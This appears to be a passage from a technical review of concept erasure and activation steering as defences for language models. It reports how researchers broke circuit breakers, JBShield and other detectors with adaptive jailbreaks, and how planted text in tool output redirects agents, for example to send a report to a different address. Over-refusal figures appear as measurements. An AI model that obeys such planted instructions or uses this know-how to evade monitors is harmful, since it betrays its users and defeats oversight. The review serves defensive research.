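Many projections equalise the class averages, and some do a lot of unnecessary damage. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, as measured by the average squared distance they move. Its formula is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average representation. The matrix W whitens the data, which means rescaling it to have the same variance in every direction. P picks out the part that covaries with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening.

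Suppose the representations have two entries and average (0, 0). The first entry has variance 9, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The averages of the two classes differ by (1, 1). LEACE changes the representation (3, 0) in three steps:

1. Whitening divides the first entry by 3. The representation becomes (1, 0) and the difference between the classes becomes (⅓, 1).
2. The part of (1, 0) that lies along (⅓, 1) is (0.1, 0.3).
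3. Undoing the whitening turns that part into (0.3, 0.3). Subtracting it from the original leaves (2.7, −0.3).

Ordinary projection would have moved the same representation to (1.5, −1.5). Both methods guard the concept equally well, but the average squared change over all the data is 1.8 for LEACE and 5 for ordinary projection. LEACE changes the representations less because the amount it removes depends mainly on the second entry. The first entry varies so much for other reasons that it predicts the class poorly.

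This edit also makes 0.1 times the first entry plus 0.9 times the second equal zero at that point in the model for every input, including ones an attacker chooses. An attacker can still look for prompts whose harmful content shows up in other combinations of entries, or rely on later layers to compute the concept again.

In practice, LEACE can erase a concept while removing little other information. One experiment in *LEACE* removed gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model. Linear classifiers could then do no better than guessing at the person's gender, while their accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Another experiment erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, by removing 17 dimensions. An earlier method removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information behind.

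Erasing a concept at every layer is harder because LEACE has to process the layers in order, computing each edit from representations that the previous edits have changed. The next table shows the results of removing part-of-speech information this way. The scores are the average number of bits each model needed to predict a byte of text, so lower is better.

| Model | No edit | Random edit of the same size | LEACE at every layer | Guessing from token frequency alone |
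|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |

The edited Pythia model predicted text worse than a rule that ignores context. Grammar is an extreme case because predicting almost every word depends on it, and removing a narrower concept might harm prediction much less. *LEACE* lists experiments on narrower concepts as future work.

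### Four points that LEACE leaves alone

Suppose a representation is equally likely to be (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and its label is the product of its two entries. The first two points have label +1 and the other two have label −1. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the representation already linearly guards the label, and LEACE changes nothing. Multiplying the two entries still recovers every label.

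The rest of a language model is not a linear predictor. The small network inside each layer can separate these classes by adding the two entries and taking the absolute value, which gives 2 for the first class and 0 for the second. Two ReLU units can do this, one for positive sums and one for negative sums. A projection can therefore satisfy the theorem and still leave later layers with the information needed to tell the classes apart.

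*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept without damaging the representation, unless the designer knows in detail how the data arose. One reason is that a representation could in principle contain the concept in encrypted form, which would make it hard to find and therefore hard to remove.

### The cost of stopping every predictor

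A more demanding goal is to make the edited representation h′ statistically independent of the concept c. Then no predictor of any kind can do better than a constant guess. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much other information can survive. It assumes that there are finitely many possible representations, that each belongs to exactly one class, and that there are more representations than classes. Under those conditions, perfect erasure requires

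I(h′; h) ≤ H(h | c)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the edited representation retains about the original. The right side is how uncertain someone would still be about the original after learning the concept.

The information h′ carries about h is the sum of what it carries about c and what it carries about h beyond c. Perfect erasure makes the first term zero, and the second can't exceed the uncertainty about h that remains once c is known.

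The four points contain 2 bits of information, and the label accounts for 1 of them, so erasing the label can leave at most 1 bit. Deleting the second entry reaches this limit. The remaining entry is 1 or −1 equally often in both classes, so it carries no information about the label. A projection can therefore sometimes achieve nonlinear erasure, but here it removes half the representation.

The limit is harder to reach when the classes' distributions have different shapes. If one class has three equally likely representations and the other has four, any fixed rule that hides the class must send all seven to the same output, which then retains no information about them. A rule that randomly assigns each representation to one of several outputs can do much better, but designing one requires knowing both distributions exactly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* includes a bound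 for imperfect erasure, under which each bit retained above the limit leaks at least one bit about the concept.

The number of bits in a concept is also a poor measure of how useful the concept is to a model. A concept with two equally common values contains only one bit, but a model may rely on that bit constantly, as the part-of-speech experiment suggests.

Researchers have tried several ways to approximate independence on real data. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) trains an ordinary projection to make the whole distributions of the classes match, not just their averages. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of everything else. The method assumes that all information about the concept lies in a subspace that a projection can remove.

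Other methods compute a large set of nonlinear features from the representation and then apply linear erasure to those features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops only predictors that are linear in the chosen features. A predictor that combines the features nonlinearly can still predict the erased concept.

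Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of dependence that is zero only when the representation and the concept are independent. Because it works gradually, they can plot how task accuracy falls as erasure proceeds. In their tests, it retained more accuracy at each level of erasure than earlier methods, and it did less damage to the representations of more capable language models. But zero dependence is a property of the full distribution, and a developer has only a sample. To estimate dependence from a sample, they have to assume that it follows a reasonably smooth pattern, so their measure could miss information hidden in a very irregular one.

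Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) give the newest theorem on nonlinear erasure in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train an encoder to turn a representation h into an erased version, and a decoder to rebuild h from the erased version and the concept's value c. They prove that if the decoder rebuilds every h perfectly and the erased version is independent of c, the erased version retains H(h | c) bits. This is the most any erased version can retain under the limit in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*.

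The same decoder can also change a concept. For example, if a developer gives it the erased version of a biography of a woman and the value "man", it returns a representation of the biography as if the subject were a man.

Simai and colleagues' theorem describes a system that meets both conditions exactly, but they don't show that training ever produces one. They also assume that the concept is independent of everything else worth keeping. That assumption is false for their main demonstration, which removes gender from biographies while preserving profession, because some professions have far more women than others. In a simulation, small departures from independence did correspondingly small damage, which is reassuring but is not a proof.

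### Leakage within groups

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this kind of association causes trouble even for linear erasure. In their main example, a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. Tubes and collapsed lungs are closely linked. A collapsed lung appears in about 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

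The covariance between a representation and the tube is the sum of two parts. The first is the covariance among patients with the same diagnosis, and the second arises because the representation and the tube are both linked to the diagnosis. LEACE makes the sum zero. If the representation still contains a linear signal about the diagnosis, the second part isn't zero, so the first must be nonzero to cancel it, which leaves some linear information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

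The problem remains even with perfect nonlinear erasure. Deleting the second entry of each of the four points hid the label completely, but someone who learns that entry from another source can multiply it by the first and recover the label.

He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead of across all patients. The next table shows results for one of their image models. Each score is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The bottom two rows give the scores of attackers who know the diagnosis.

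| Task | No edit | LEACE | Within-diagnosis version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, nonlinear predictor | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

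LEACE mainly harmed linear predictors of the diagnosis, and the within-diagnosis version avoided about three quarters of that loss without making the best attacker any stronger. Neither version came close to stopping that attacker. The within-diagnosis version also loses LEACE's original guarantee, because the tube can again be predicted across all patients through the diagnosis. On celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly linked, its advantage was too small to pass the statistical test that He and colleagues set in advance.

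The biography experiment in *LEACE* was an early sign of the same problem. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a given profession was 0.198 before the edit and 0.084 after it, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited representations. The edit makes the average representations of men and women equal over the whole sample, which doesn't imply equal treatment within a profession.

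Hazardous knowledge probably raises the same difficulty. Text about making a pathogen more dangerous is nearly always about biology. If a developer uses LEACE to hide the overall difference between hazardous and harmless text, the model either loses linear information about whether a text concerns biology or keeps linear information that separates hazardous biology from ordinary biology. The developer would care most about separating hazardous from ordinary biology.

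On the photographs used to compute the edit, a linear predictor trained on the edited representations scored exactly 0.5 for every attribute and every model, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear attackers scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on average, and nonlinear attackers between 0.863 and 0.903. The linear attackers did slightly better than chance because the edit relies on averages estimated from a finite sample, and more data would shrink their advantage. More data wouldn't help against nonlinear attackers, which the theorem doesn't cover. Since the theorem guarantees that a linear probe can do no better than chance on the fitting data, a developer who reports that result has confirmed only that the software works.

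These results concern image models, so the exact scores may not carry over to language models, but the theorems still apply because they hold for vectors from any source.

### How steering trades helpfulness for alignment

Projection theorems concern what someone can read from a representation. Wolf and colleagues instead analyse what the model does when a developer steers it. They make three assumptions:

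1. Steering with strength r shifts the model's final representation by a distance λr.
2. The shift favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one. Along the direction of the shift, the vectors for the two kinds of answer are at least Δ apart.
3. On unrelated questions, the shift raises or lowers the score of each likely answer at random.

They measure alignment by B, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. B therefore runs from −1 to 1, and B₀ is its value without steering. The first two assumptions imply that steering multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e^(Δλr), which gives

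B ≥ tanh( ½Δλr + artanh B₀ )

Tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 and is nearly straight in the middle, so alignment there rises roughly in proportion to r. The main statement of the theorem leaves out the ½, but the proof in the appendix correctly includes it.

The third assumption gives a limit on helpfulness, which is the probability P of answering an unrelated question correctly:

P ≤ P₀ / ( P₀ + (1 − P₀) · a · (1 + ½s²r²) )

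P₀ is the probability without steering, s measures how much noise steering adds to the answers, and a is a number no greater than ½ that makes the bound looser. The bound can fail for a small share of questions. Random shifts help the right answer about as often as they hurt it, so weak steering does little damage, and the loss grows with the square of r.

The next table gives an example with values in the range that Wolf and colleagues found by fitting the bounds to real models. The unsteered model gives an aligned answer 25% of the time and gets 80% of unrelated questions right. I set ½Δλ = 1, s = ½ and a = ½.

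| Strength r | Aligned answers, at least | Correct answers to unrelated questions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 89% |
| 1 | 71% | 88% |
| 2 | 95% | 84% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 8 | Over 99.99% | 47% |

Moderate steering appears to align most answers with little loss here. At r = 2, nearly all answers are aligned, and the second bound doesn't imply any loss until r reaches about 2.8. But that bound is only an upper limit, so the real loss could begin earlier. In experiments on 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the model's usual behaviour, with a modest drop in correct answers.

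Wolf and colleagues conclude that strong enough steering can produce an aligned response to any adversarial attack. Under their assumptions, this is true only if the developer can choose the strength after seeing the attack. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt that cuts the unsteered model's share of aligned answers from 25% to 0.5%. Getting back to 99.9% then takes a strength of 6.1 instead of 4, and the limit on correct answers falls from 73% to 59%. A more effective prompt would require even stronger steering, so no single strength works for every prompt. This is hard to see in the formal corollary because one of its conditions is backwards. The corollary covers prompts for which B₀ is below some limit, but the calculation works only when B₀ is at or above that limit.

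The first assumption is also least secure against strong attacks, which call for a large r, because the final representation moves in proportion to r only when r is fairly small. The second assumption requires a gap between every aligned answer and every misaligned one, but the experiments measured the distance between the centres of the two groups. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version that allows a few misaligned answers on the wrong side of the gap. In that version the steering strength has an upper limit, because steering also makes those misplaced answers more likely. Their experiments used plain harmful requests and racist statements, so they don't test the claim about adversarial attacks.

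### BarrierSteer

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) borrow a method from robotics that intervenes only near danger. Engineers use a control barrier function b, which is positive when a machine is in a safe state and negative when it is in an unsafe one. A controller adjusts the machine's movement when it would otherwise cross from a safe state to an unsafe one.

Nobody can write down such a function for a language model, so Tran and colleagues train neural networks to approximate it. They record the representations at layer 20 while the model writes safe and unsafe answers, and train the networks to output positive values for representations from safe answers and negative values for those from unsafe ones. They label every token of an unsafe answer as unsafe, even if most of its words are harmless. Developers can train separate functions for different kinds of harm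 and combine them into one function B that is positive only if all of them are.

While the model runs, BarrierSteer treats the change from one token's representation to the next as a movement. If the new representation h has a negative B, the defence replaces the proposed movement with the closest movement u that satisfies

∇B(h)·u + αB(h) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇B(h) is the direction in which B rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction.

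In the earlier toy example, suppose a representation is safe if its component along r = (0.6, 0.8) is at most 3, so B(h) = 3 − h·r. The model moves the representation from (2, 1), with a component of 2, to (5, 5), with a component of 7 and B = −4. With α = 0.01, the rule requires the component to fall by at least 0.04 instead of rising by 5. The smallest correction moves the representation to (1.976, 0.968), with a component of 1.96, which is safe.

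If the model had already been at (5, 5) and proposed to stay there, the same rule would have lowered the component only from 7 to 6.96. The theorem states that a representation inside the safe region stays there, and that one outside moves back toward it at a rate set by α. At α = 0.01, halving a violation at the guaranteed rate would take about 69 tokens. Both guarantees depend on a simplified model of how representations change from one token to the next, which Tran and colleagues assume holds only over a single step.

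The researchers tested BarrierSteer on nine known attacks and one adaptive attack. The training data included the nine known attacks, applied to different harmful requests, but not the adaptive one. The table gives attack success rates and scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, before and after adding the defence.

| Model | Nine known attacks | Adaptive attack | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
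| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

Known attacks almost never worked, but the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time on Gemma. That success rate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across training runs, so the protection may depend heavily on which barrier the model learns in a given run.

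Tran and colleagues' claim that BarrierSteer preserves a model's abilities mostly holds, but Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost half. Three other steering methods in the same comparison caused a similar drop, so the problem may not be specific to BarrierSteer.

Stronger correction helps against the adaptive attack but makes the model much less useful. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen cut the attack's success rate from 24.8% to 2.7%. It also raised the share of harmless prompts the model refused from 29% to 77% and lowered its MMLU score from 55.7% to 37.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. This broadly matches the trade-off that Wolf and colleagues describe, though their theorem covers fixed vectors and not corrections of this kind.

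The learned barrier seems to work better than simpler designs. Tran and colleagues trained barriers on 14 kinds of harm and combined them, which cut Qwen's rate of harmful answers from 22.8% to 0.9%. The rate was 2.9% when they used linear functions instead of neural networks. Using the barrier only to decide when to apply a fixed steering vector also worked less well. The method adds 2.4 milliseconds for each token it corrects, compared with 191 for the closest competing method.

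The paper states that its guarantee holds only if the learned barrier captures the intended notion of safety, and that it covers representations, not the text the model writes. If an attacker finds a prompt that leads to a dangerous answer while B stays positive, the defence makes no correction, and this does not contradict the theorem.

### The adversary in each theorem

Randomized smoothing's guarantee holds even if the attacker studies the finished defence and then chooses any change within the certified radius. None of the theorems about projection and steering gives a guarantee against an attacker who can choose the prompt after studying the defence.

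| Theorem | Adversary it covers | Outside the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Linear guardedness, in *LEACE* | Every linear predictor of the concept, on the data used to compute the edit | Nonlinear predictors, later layers and new kinds of input |
| Within-group guardedness, by He and colleagues | Every linear predictor that knows the task label, on the same data | Nonlinear predictors, and linear ones that infer the concept through the task |
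| Perfect erasure, in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* | Every predictor that sees only the edited representation | Inputs from a different distribution, and predictors with further information |
| Nonlinear guardedness, by Simai and colleagues | Every predictor, if reconstruction and independence are both perfect | Any system that training has only brought close to those conditions |
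| Alignment under steering, by Wolf and colleagues | One fixed prompt that satisfies the assumptions | An attacker who chooses the prompt after the developer sets the strength |
| Helpfulness under steering, by Wolf and colleagues | None, since it concerns ordinary questions | Questions related to the steered behaviour |
| Staying in the safe region, by Tran and colleagues | None directly, since it concerns one step of a simplified model | Prompts that lead to harmful text while the barrier stays positive |

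All seven results also assume that the model's weights are fixed, so none covers an attacker who can train the model further. Even if a representation contains no information about a concept, the model may be able to relearn the concept quickly.

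## How representation-level defences fare against informed attackers

No theorem about projection or steering covers an attacker who studies the finished defence, so the only evidence about such attackers comes from attacks on real defences. In the cases below, the attackers do not change the model's weights, but some can change its internal vectors as well as its input text.

Outside researchers found that two well-known defences, circuit breakers and JBShield, were much weaker than their designers' tests had suggested. Several newer defences were tested against informed attackers from the start and did better, but only against some kinds of attack and only in their designers' own tests.

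### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024 as a defence meant to work against any kind of attack. In their hardest test, the attacker could alter the model's input vectors without limit. This attack succeeded 15.7% of the time against Mistral with circuit breakers and 9.6% against Llama-3 with circuit breakers. These low rates suggested a problem with the test. Athalye and colleagues had pointed out years earlier that an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, so when one fails, the attack itself is probably faulty.

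In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repaired the attack by giving the search a better way of choosing its steps and a more sensible starting point. This raised its success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3. They then judged 20 answers to each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. By that measure, the attack succeeded on every request against both models, even though they had not tuned its settings.

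The last increase partly reflects the extra tries, but an attacker with this much access can easily produce 20 answers. A lenient judge doesn't explain the increase. When Schwinn and Geisler checked the judge's verdicts by hand, 1 of 20 apparent successes was really a failure, and 3 of 20 apparent failures were really successes.

The attack requires altering a model's internal vectors, which a company's customers can't do, so Schwinn and Geisler say it matters mostly for models anyone can download. Its success shows that the original test of circuit breakers used a weak attack. It doesn't show that rerouting makes a model worse, because the attack also succeeded every time against three ordinary models.

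People with far less access also got past circuit breakers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues had experienced testers attack four defences through an ordinary chat window. The testers could hold a conversation with the model but couldn't see its internals or write the start of its reply. Up to three testers tried each of 240 harmful requests, for at most 30 minutes each, and human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the apparent successes. The next table compares the testers' success rates with the combined success rates of six automated attacks, which count a request as broken if any of the six worked.

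| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | People, over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa, which trains on the model's outputs | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet, a closed model from Zou and colleagues | 0.0% | 70.4% |

The automated figure for Cygnet comes from its designers' own tests, so the two numbers in that row aren't strictly comparable. Even so, Cygnet looked safer than the rerouted model under automated attack, but human attackers broke it more often. Li and colleagues released 537 successful conversations from the whole project.

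Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, so this study doesn't contradict them, but it undermines the assumption that automated single-turn attacks can stand in for a determined person. The testers were human and also had several turns, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

The testers also attacked a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that pushes a model's representations of hazardous text toward a random point. They recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 biology questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined. They had no technical training in biosecurity and together spent 240 hours on the work. Prompting alone could therefore still recover at least some of the suppressed knowledge.

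The rerouted Llama-3 also refused more harmless requests. In an independent check, it refused 38.5% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 4% for the original model. Zou and colleagues had measured a much smaller rise, from 2.2% to 6.2%, on real user conversations. The independent check probably found a larger rise because its prompts were written to sound harmful. Some people would accept a few wrong refusals of such prompts, but any model can block more attacks by refusing more often, so part of the improvement under attack may have come from a lower threshold for refusal.

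The best remaining argument for circuit breakers is that they make attacks take more effort. A defence that made every success take four times as many attempts would be useful, even if it never stopped anyone completely. The human study gives this argument some support, since rerouting held up better than the other three defences and a successful conversation took 13.9 minutes on average. That would deter a casual user, though probably not someone who badly wanted a particular answer. An attacker may also be able to reuse a successful conversation.

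### JBShield and its successor

JBShield looks for two signals in the representation of a prompt's last token. The "toxic" signal separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" signal separates disguised harmful requests from plain ones. JBShield flags a prompt only if both signals exceed their thresholds. A second component can then strengthen the toxic signal, which should prompt a refusal, and weaken the jailbreak signal.

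The JBShield paper reports that an adaptive attack had a 0% success rate against the defence on Llama-3-8B. But the paper doesn't describe the attack in detail, and the attack's code wasn't released, so other researchers couldn't tell whether the result reflected a strong defence or a weak attack.

*Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026) re-evaluated the defence against an attacker who knew the model's weights and the detector's directions and thresholds. The first attack was designed only to suppress refusal, and it succeeded at most 6.1% of the time because JBShield caught nearly every prompt. That result alone would have roughly confirmed the original claim. The final attack was designed to suppress refusal and fool the detector together, and its success rate averaged 46.2% across five main settings, with a high of 53.4%.

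These percentages leave out requests for which the search never produced a candidate prompt, so the 53.4% corresponds to 47 successes out of all 100 requests. An intermediate attack that targeted only the detector also succeeded on 47, so fooling the detector seems to have been the step that mattered.

JBShield failed because it assumed that a jailbreak would trigger both its toxic signal and its jailbreak signal. The final attack triggered the jailbreak signal every time but almost always kept the toxic signal below its threshold, which was enough to evade detection. Recalibrating the detector with different numbers of examples didn't fix this, and the attack success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%. The steering component did help, cutting the highest attack success rate in the main settings from 53.4% to 30.7%.

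The same researchers then designed a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely a prompt's representations line up with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five token positions, which gives a list of 15 numbers, f. It then computes how unusual the list is for a harmless prompt:

d = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) )

Here μ is the average list for harmless prompts, and Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. If there were only one number, d would be its distance from the average in standard deviations. With 15 numbers, an unusual combination counts as distant even if each number looks normal by itself. RTV also calculates each prompt's distance from openly harmful prompts and flags any prompt that is far from both groups, so an attacker can no longer escape detection by lowering a single score.

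With its threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts that the researchers had made to fool JBShield. They then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it worked. Their strongest attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

The formula printed for this attack gives one term the wrong sign. The term should make a prompt look more harmless to the detector. But it shrinks as the distance d from harmless prompts grows, and the search minimises the total, so the term favours prompts that look less harmless. This may only be a misprint. However, the researchers tried five weights for the term and the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term were weakening the attack. Until someone repeats the test with the sign corrected, the 7% figure can't support much confidence in RTV.

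RTV is also worse than JBShield at catching some ordinary jailbreaks. It caught 58% of PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, compared with 77% and 97% for JBShield. But RTV needs no example jailbreaks, whereas JBShield needs about 30 from each attack family. The experiments used only Llama-3-8B. Earlier work cited in *Revisiting JBShield* reports that attackers have also evaded several other detectors that read activations.

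### CounterSteer

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, September 2026) uses steering against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read. The paper's working hypothesis is that when a model obeys planted text, its representations of that text contain a signal that marks it as an instruction. Removing the signal should let the model use the text as information without obeying it.

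The recipe for finding this signal has four main stages, which a developer repeats for each model:

1. Run the model on many planted instructions with different wording, and subtract its average representation of the ones it resisted from its average representation of the ones it followed.
2. Drop candidate directions that change too much between samples, or that fail on a style of wording left out of the first stage.
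3. Check that subtracting the direction makes the model less obedient to planted text and that adding it makes the model more obedient, without stopping it from doing its job.
4. Choose the layers and the strength α, and then leave them fixed.

The third stage eliminated some promising candidates. One direction separated attacks from harmless text very well, but steering along it left the attack success rate at about 30%. The direction probably reflected the model's decision without influencing it. A direction that detects attacks well may therefore be useless for preventing them.

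When the finished defence is running, it changes the representation h of every token in a tool's output as the model first reads it:

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

The direction d has length 1, and σ is the usual spread of representations along it. The rest of the formula restores the vector's original length. In the earlier toy example, with d = (0.6, 0.8) and ασ = 5, the representation (5, 5) becomes (2, 1), and restoring its length gives about (6.3, 3.2).

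JBShield decides which prompts are dangerous, but CounterSteer treats all tool output the same way, so it makes no decision that an attacker could flip. CounterSteer doesn't directly edit the user's words or the model's own, and it leaves conversations without tool output unchanged.

Russinovich tested five models ranging from 8 to 106 billion parameters. The fixed attacks in the next table come from AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. The adaptive attacker, AutoDojo, rewrites each planted text over six rounds, using the defended agent's responses as feedback. The last column gives each defended model's performance on ordinary tasks as a share of its performance with no defence.

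| Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacker | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% → 7.9% | 67.3% → 17.5% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% → 7.2% | 73.0% → 18.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% → 5.0% | 37.7% → 30.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% → 0.6% | Not tested | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% → 5.6% | Not tested | 100% |

On the first two models, CounterSteer prevented about three quarters of the adaptive attacker's successes. On Llama it prevented less than a fifth, but Llama was a poor test because it could complete only about a quarter of the tasks to begin with.

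The attacker also gained little from adapting. On gpt-oss-20b, the four starting texts alone succeeded 14.7% of the time, and six rounds of rewriting added only 2.8 percentage points. This is encouraging, but the attacker had only six rounds. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per target when they broke most of the twelve defences they tested.

Four other defences did slightly better than CounterSteer against the adaptive attacker on gpt-oss-20b. Two were filters that cut performance on ordinary tasks to at most 58% of normal. A third slowed the agent by making it reread its context, and cut performance to 78%. The fourth, SecAlign, preserved about as much performance as CounterSteer but requires retraining the model. On Qwen3-30B, CounterSteer had the lowest attack success rate of the five defences.

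Russinovich also gave an attacker the exact vector and strength used on gpt-oss-20b, and let it optimise its texts using gradients through the defended model. The attack succeeded in 2 of 52 episodes. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 13%. The attack may also have been weak, because on the undefended model its optimised texts succeeded in 22 episodes, while plain planted instructions succeeded in 26. The result suggests the defence doesn't depend on keeping the vector secret, but a better attack might still defeat it.

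Russinovich also tested for a weakness in the edit's formula. The edit subtracts a fixed amount, so it rotates long vectors less than short ones. If an attacker could make the representations of planted text 25% longer, the success rate of one type of attack would rise from 9.6% to 59.6%. The texts tested lengthened them by only about 1%. The assumption that attackers can't lengthen these vectors much held in this test, but nobody has proved it.

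CounterSteer is much weaker when the attacker alters a detail of an action the user wanted. For example, the user asks the agent to send a report, and planted text makes it send the report to a different address. On gpt-oss-20b, an attacker with 24 wordings to choose from achieved this kind of change in 13 of 18 test cases, compared with all 18 without the defence. When the attacker instead tried to make the agent call a different tool, the attack succeeded in 3 of 18 cases. The defence did reduce the average success rate of attempts to alter a detail, from 70.8% to 30.3%.

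Some of the most effective wordings were mild corrections that claimed no authority, whereas the vector came mostly from instructions that did. Where the edit is applied also seems to matter. A linear predictor trained on the model's representations of the planted text did barely better than chance at predicting whether the model would use the attacker's detail, but the same kind of predictor did well at the point where the model wrote the detail. Whether the model uses the detail seems to be determined during its reasoning, after it has processed the edited text. Steering the model while it wrote barely helped, and the attacker still succeeded in 11 of 18 cases.

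By design, CounterSteer also doesn't cover tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document. On gpt-oss-20b, every fixed attack that got through was of this kind, and none succeeded in the other 141 cases. This is a reasonable limit on the claim, since the user arguably asked the agent to obey the document, but an attacker who knows about it can exploit it. In banking tasks, where the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, the adaptive attacker succeeded 46% of the time. Its best planted text was a false entry in the bill, which contained no instruction for the defence to suppress.

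Finally, the edit makes it harder for the model to use some text. With test questions placed inside tool output, gpt-oss-20b did as well as before on school mathematics, but its MMLU score fell by 10.8 percentage points and its score for following detailed instructions fell by 15.2. Edits of the same size in random directions did at least as much harm to ordinary tasks, so much of the loss seems to come from disturbing the representations in any direction.

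### Activation Consistency Training

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) change how a model is trained instead of editing the model while it runs. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) teaches the model to treat a disguised request as it would treat the plain one.

Each training example pairs a clean prompt with a "wrapped" one. For jailbreaks, these are a plain harmful request and a rewritten version that fooled the model. For prompt injection, they are a task with clean data and the same task with an instruction planted in the data. Both prompts end in the same few tokens, usually about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Training minimises

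L = E[ Σ ‖ h_new(wrapped) − h_old(clean) ‖² ]

where the sum runs over every layer and each of the shared tokens, and h_old comes from a frozen copy of the original model. In the toy example, if the plain request gives (5, 5) and the disguised one gives (2, 1), the loss is 9 + 16 = 25. It reaches zero only when the disguise makes no difference. A similar loss on harmless prompts limits other changes.

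Rerouting moves harmful representations away from where they were but does not specify where they should go. ACT gives each disguised request a definite target, the state in which the original model already refuses. With ACT, the developer also does not need to supervise the long reasoning that newer models write before answering.

Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. The jailbreak attacker was given the model's replies and scores for its earlier attempts, and had 40 attempts at each request. The injection attacker had eight attempts to make the model begin its answer with a particular word. In both cases, one success was enough. For comparison, the researchers also used the same prompt pairs to train models on outputs, with the original model's answer to the clean prompt as the target.

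| Model | Jailbreaks, no defence | Jailbreaks, output training | Jailbreaks, ACT | Injections, no defence | Injections, output training | Injections, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 57.4% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 100% | 80.6% | 63.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 90.9% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
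| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 100% | 98.1% | 96.3% |

ACT stopped almost all jailbreaks on three models but missed a noticeable number on the other two. It was much weaker against planted instructions, and on Gemma it gave almost no protection against them.

The fixed tests gave very different results. On Qwen3-8B, a fixed set of planted instructions succeeded against ACT 0.7% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the trained attacker. Part of that gap comes from giving the trained attacker eight tries. But the fixed tests also ranked the two methods in the wrong order on GPT-OSS-20B, where output training did better on all three fixed benchmarks and ACT did better against the attacker that had learned from the defended model.

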